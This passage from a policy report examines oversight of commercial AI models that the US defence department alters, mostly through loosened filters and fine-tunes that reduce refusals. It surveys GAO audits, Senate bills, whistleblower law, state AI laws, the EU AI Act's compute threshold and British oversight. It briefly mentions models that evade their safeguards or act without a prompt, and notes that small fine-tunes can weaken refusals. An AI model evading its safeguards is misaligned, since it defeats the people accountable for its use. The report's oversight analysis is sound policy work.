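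GAO did not specifically study altered commercial models, so its findings do not show how often the department removes safeguards or fails to test the altered models. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that the sample cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 AI uses by February. The survey took place between June and August 2025, before Hegseth told the department to move faster in his January 2026 strategy. Some projects were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know the monitoring plan.

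The findings still matter for altered systems because the same department would have to test and monitor those systems. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the programme's 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April 2026. The council where officials discuss responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and it still had no charter. The department agreed to write a charter and address the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

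Officials cannot easily enforce the tenets either. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they were a memo rather than "a department instruction".

The office responsible for the programme has also lost some independence. In August 2025 it stopped reporting to the deputy secretary and began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The office also leads the section 1533 team, so the people who write the assessment framework work for the under secretary, Emil Michael, who pressed Anthropic for fewer limits.

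GAO notes that the January 2026 strategy also treats its call for models free from usage policy limits as part of responsible AI at the department. An official could therefore count removing a vendor's limit as compliance with the responsible-AI programme. Auditors should ask for the test results behind a claim of compliance, because the claim alone is no longer evidence that anyone considered the safeguard.

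### Bills in Congress and the limits of its oversight

A Senate bill from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand would require more reporting by large AI contractors. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported on 8 October that it would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the department, subject to other conditions. They would have to report:

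- national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovery
- material vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem is material
- past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted on its own without a prompt.

Each company would also certify every 90 days that its information was still accurate. An examiner could use these reports to check whether the base model had a known fault before the vendor altered it. But the reports would go to the department, which already knows about the alterations it has requested. The threshold could also miss a developer that sells through another company, depending on how the final text counts the contract.

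A separate bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4656, defines a "covered contract" to include fine-tuning, hosting and integrating a model for the department. Other bills could borrow this wording because it covers altering a model, however many people use the result.

The defence act for fiscal year 2027 appears to be unfinished. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiators are still working on the text, and Defense Daily's *Kaine* quotes Senator Tim Kaine predicting that Congress would settle it at the same time as defence spending. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the July drafts from the House and Senate included provisions on AI incident reporting. The House draft also called for procedures to identify the commanders responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force with AI. These procedures would make it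 harder for officers to blame the software, but they would not identify who approved removing a safeguard.

Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without a new law, and Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. However, President Trump issued an order in November requiring federal contractors to consult the White House before they answer congressional inquiries. *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that contractors must also withhold communications the White House considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts. The White House says the order protects executive privilege from committees that harass private companies.

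Presidents of both parties have claimed this privilege, and courts have accepted it within limits. But the order gives a vendor a strong commercial reason to stay silent about a filter it loosened at the government's request, so committees should also demand the records from the agency and ask the inspector general for an independent copy.

### Inspectors general, courts and whistleblowers

Inspectors general can already examine how an agency buys and uses AI. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* covered that office's governance and purchasing of AI. By the time the report came out, the inspector general had verified the correction for one recommendation and closed it. The other was "resolved", meaning only that managers had agreed to act. An inspector general who examines an altered system should also distinguish agreed fixes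 from verified ones, and retest the system before closing a finding.

However, inspectors general depend on the president's tolerance. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them, including the defence department's. In September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice and reasons, but did not reinstate the inspectors.

Courts can order compensation and force parties to produce documents. Anthropic's lawsuits revealed more about Claude Gov than the company's announcement had, but only because the vendor and the customer were in a dispute. Someone who suspects that an agency has used an altered model to spy on them would have a much harder time in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the claimants could not show that the government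 was certain to intercept their communications. Even a claimant with evidence may lose access to it if the government successfully invokes the state secrets privilege.

Under the False Claims Act, a vendor that knowingly lies about meeting an important contract term in order to get paid may owe three times the government's loss, and an employee who brings the case can receive a share. For example, a vendor could face a claim if it certified that a surveillance filter was running after its engineers had switched it off. But the Supreme Court held in 2016 that if the government keeps paying when it knows about a breach, that is strong evidence that the term was not important, so the case would probably fail if the agency had asked for the filter to be off.

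American law protects defence contractors' employees who report certain problems to Congress, an inspector general or the Government Accountability Office. These problems include violations of law related to a contract, abuse of authority, and substantial and specific dangers to public safety. An engineer who reports secret profiling of citizens would have a good claim to protection. One who reports a lawful but reckless change to a filter would need to show that the danger was specific enough.

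That law does not cover contractors' staff at the intelligence agencies. They have separate protections if they use approved channels, but generally cannot enforce them in court. Whichever rules apply, giving classified details to a journalist can lead to prosecution. Vendors should tell their cleared staff which officials may lawfully receive a report, since an engineer who reports to the wrong person could go to prison. President Trump's November order cannot repeal protections that Congress enacted, but an employee who reads only the company's instructions may not know that.

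### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in the developer's later fine-tuning. The developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Supplying a retrained model to one customer could require a report, but the law does not define a substantial modification. Adding a new filter around an unchanged model is less likely to require one.

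The law has several exceptions that matter for government customers. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. Developers may redact reports to protect national security, although they must explain the redactions as far as they can. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A defence agency could therefore prevent disclosure by putting a secrecy clause in the contract.

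New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which was amended and now resembles California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. On 17 November 2026, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, according to a notice alongside Crowell & Moring's *Trump’s “Cost Efficiency Initiative” Expected to Decrease Federal Contracting*. Both laws mainly require disclosure, and neither appears to require an independent audit of each customer's version.

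It is unconfirmed whether the Illinois audit law covers customer-specific versions of a model. An examiner should check whether the law's definition of a model includes later modifications, and whether the auditor tests the model or only checks that the developer follows its own published safety framework. If the auditor only checks compliance with the framework, and the framework describes only the base system, the auditor would have nothing to check an altered system against.

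State laws may also be short-lived. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that the 2027 defence act could include another attempt to override them.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU AI Act's exclusion for military, defence and national security systems applies only when a system is used exclusively for those purposes. If an army lends a system to the police for ordinary criminal investigations, the Act applies to that use. The exclusion also refers to systems rather than models, so a developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU keeps its duties for that model even if it also sells it to a defence ministry. It is less clear whether those duties apply to a separate model supplied only to armed forces.

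A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model can itself become a model provider, with duties that include technical documentation. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 say this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original model. For an original trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is:

5 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations

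A fine-tune that uses 10²¹ operations is a tiny share of the original:

10²¹ ÷ (5 × 10²⁵) = 0.00002, or 0.002%

| Modification by another company | Operations | Share of the original | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system instructions or filter threshold | None for training | 0% | No |
| Fine-tune to reduce refusals | 10²¹ | 0.002% | No |
| Fine-tune 1,000 times as large | 10²⁴ | 2% | No |
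| More than a third of the original training | Over 1.7 × 10²⁵ | Over 33% | Yes |

Reaching the computing threshold would take more than 16,000 fine-tunes of the smaller size. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. Even one of the smaller fine-tunes could therefore train a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token on about 1.7 billion tokens. Researchers have weakened models' refusals with far less training data.

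The Commission counts operations for practical reasons. Companies can calculate the number before they start, and the high threshold spares thousands of small firms from a model provider's paperwork when they adapt a model to their own documents. But the number doesn't measure the effect of a change. A fine-tune that teaches a model legal vocabulary can use as much computing as one that removes its refusals about weapons. The guidelines call the threshold indicative, so the Commission could add a second test for whether a modification weakens safeguards against severe risks.

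Several duties apply whatever the amount of computing:

- The original developer remains responsible for its model. The Commission treats later changes by the developer, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's life. If the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations, the developer must keep evaluating it and reduce those risks.
- A company that turns a general system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a chatbot to assess asylum applications, becomes the provider of that high-risk system. The main high-risk duties do not apply yet.
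- Once they do, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to assign human oversight and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- Data protection law still applies to most civilian uses of personal data.

The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can be liable as its manufacturer, and a court can presume a defect if the defendant refuses to disclose relevant evidence. This presumption is useful when change records are missing. But the rules compensate for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so the 19 days that the traveller in the invented case spent in detention would not be enough for a claim.

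### Britain

Britain has no general law on advanced AI models, and its AI Security Institute tests them without statutory powers to demand access. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's internal rules on dependable AI, makes named senior officers responsible for AI within the armed forces. That helps an investigator find the person who accepted a risk, but the ministry enforces the rules itself.

Britain's oversight of surveillance is stronger. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects how the intelligence agencies use their powers, and judges review many warrants before they take effect. People who suspect unlawful surveillance can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can examine secret evidence and award compensation. They do not first have to prove that an agency watched them, the requirement that defeated the claimants in *Clapper*. None of these bodies has a specific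 duty to test an altered model, but the commissioner could ask how such a model selected the people an agency investigated.

### Secrecy, speed and public reporting

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some details secret. An enemy who knew a filter's threshold could write messages that pass just below it, and a list of customers could reveal an operation. Reports also take up the time of people who understand the system. A division with three staff cannot review every small change at a department with at least 378 AI uses.

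Hegseth has argued most strongly for speed. In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, he said that the national security risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". If an adversary can adopt a better model in weeks, a six-month review could leave soldiers with a worse one. But a fast deployment can fail in the field, and soldiers may stop using a tool that has misled them. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI".

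The case for public reporting is that secret oversight can fail without anyone outside noticing. The department's responsible-AI council stopped meeting for months, and the public learned of it from GAO more than a year later. The department is also exempt, as GAO notes, from the inventories of AI uses that other agencies submit, so outsiders cannot count its systems. Without some public information, voters cannot judge whether the government should have a less restricted system, and an injured person may never learn that such a system was involved.

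Section 1061 offers a reasonable compromise. Its notices on autonomous weapons are unclassified but can have a classified annex, and they are due after the waiver, so they do not delay urgent work. Congress could require the same kind of notice for every removed safeguard that affects people's rights or physical safety. The public part would name the agency and give the details proposed for the contract's annual public summary, and the annex would contain the thresholds and operational details. An agency that cannot supply even the public part within 30 days probably lacks an adequate change record.
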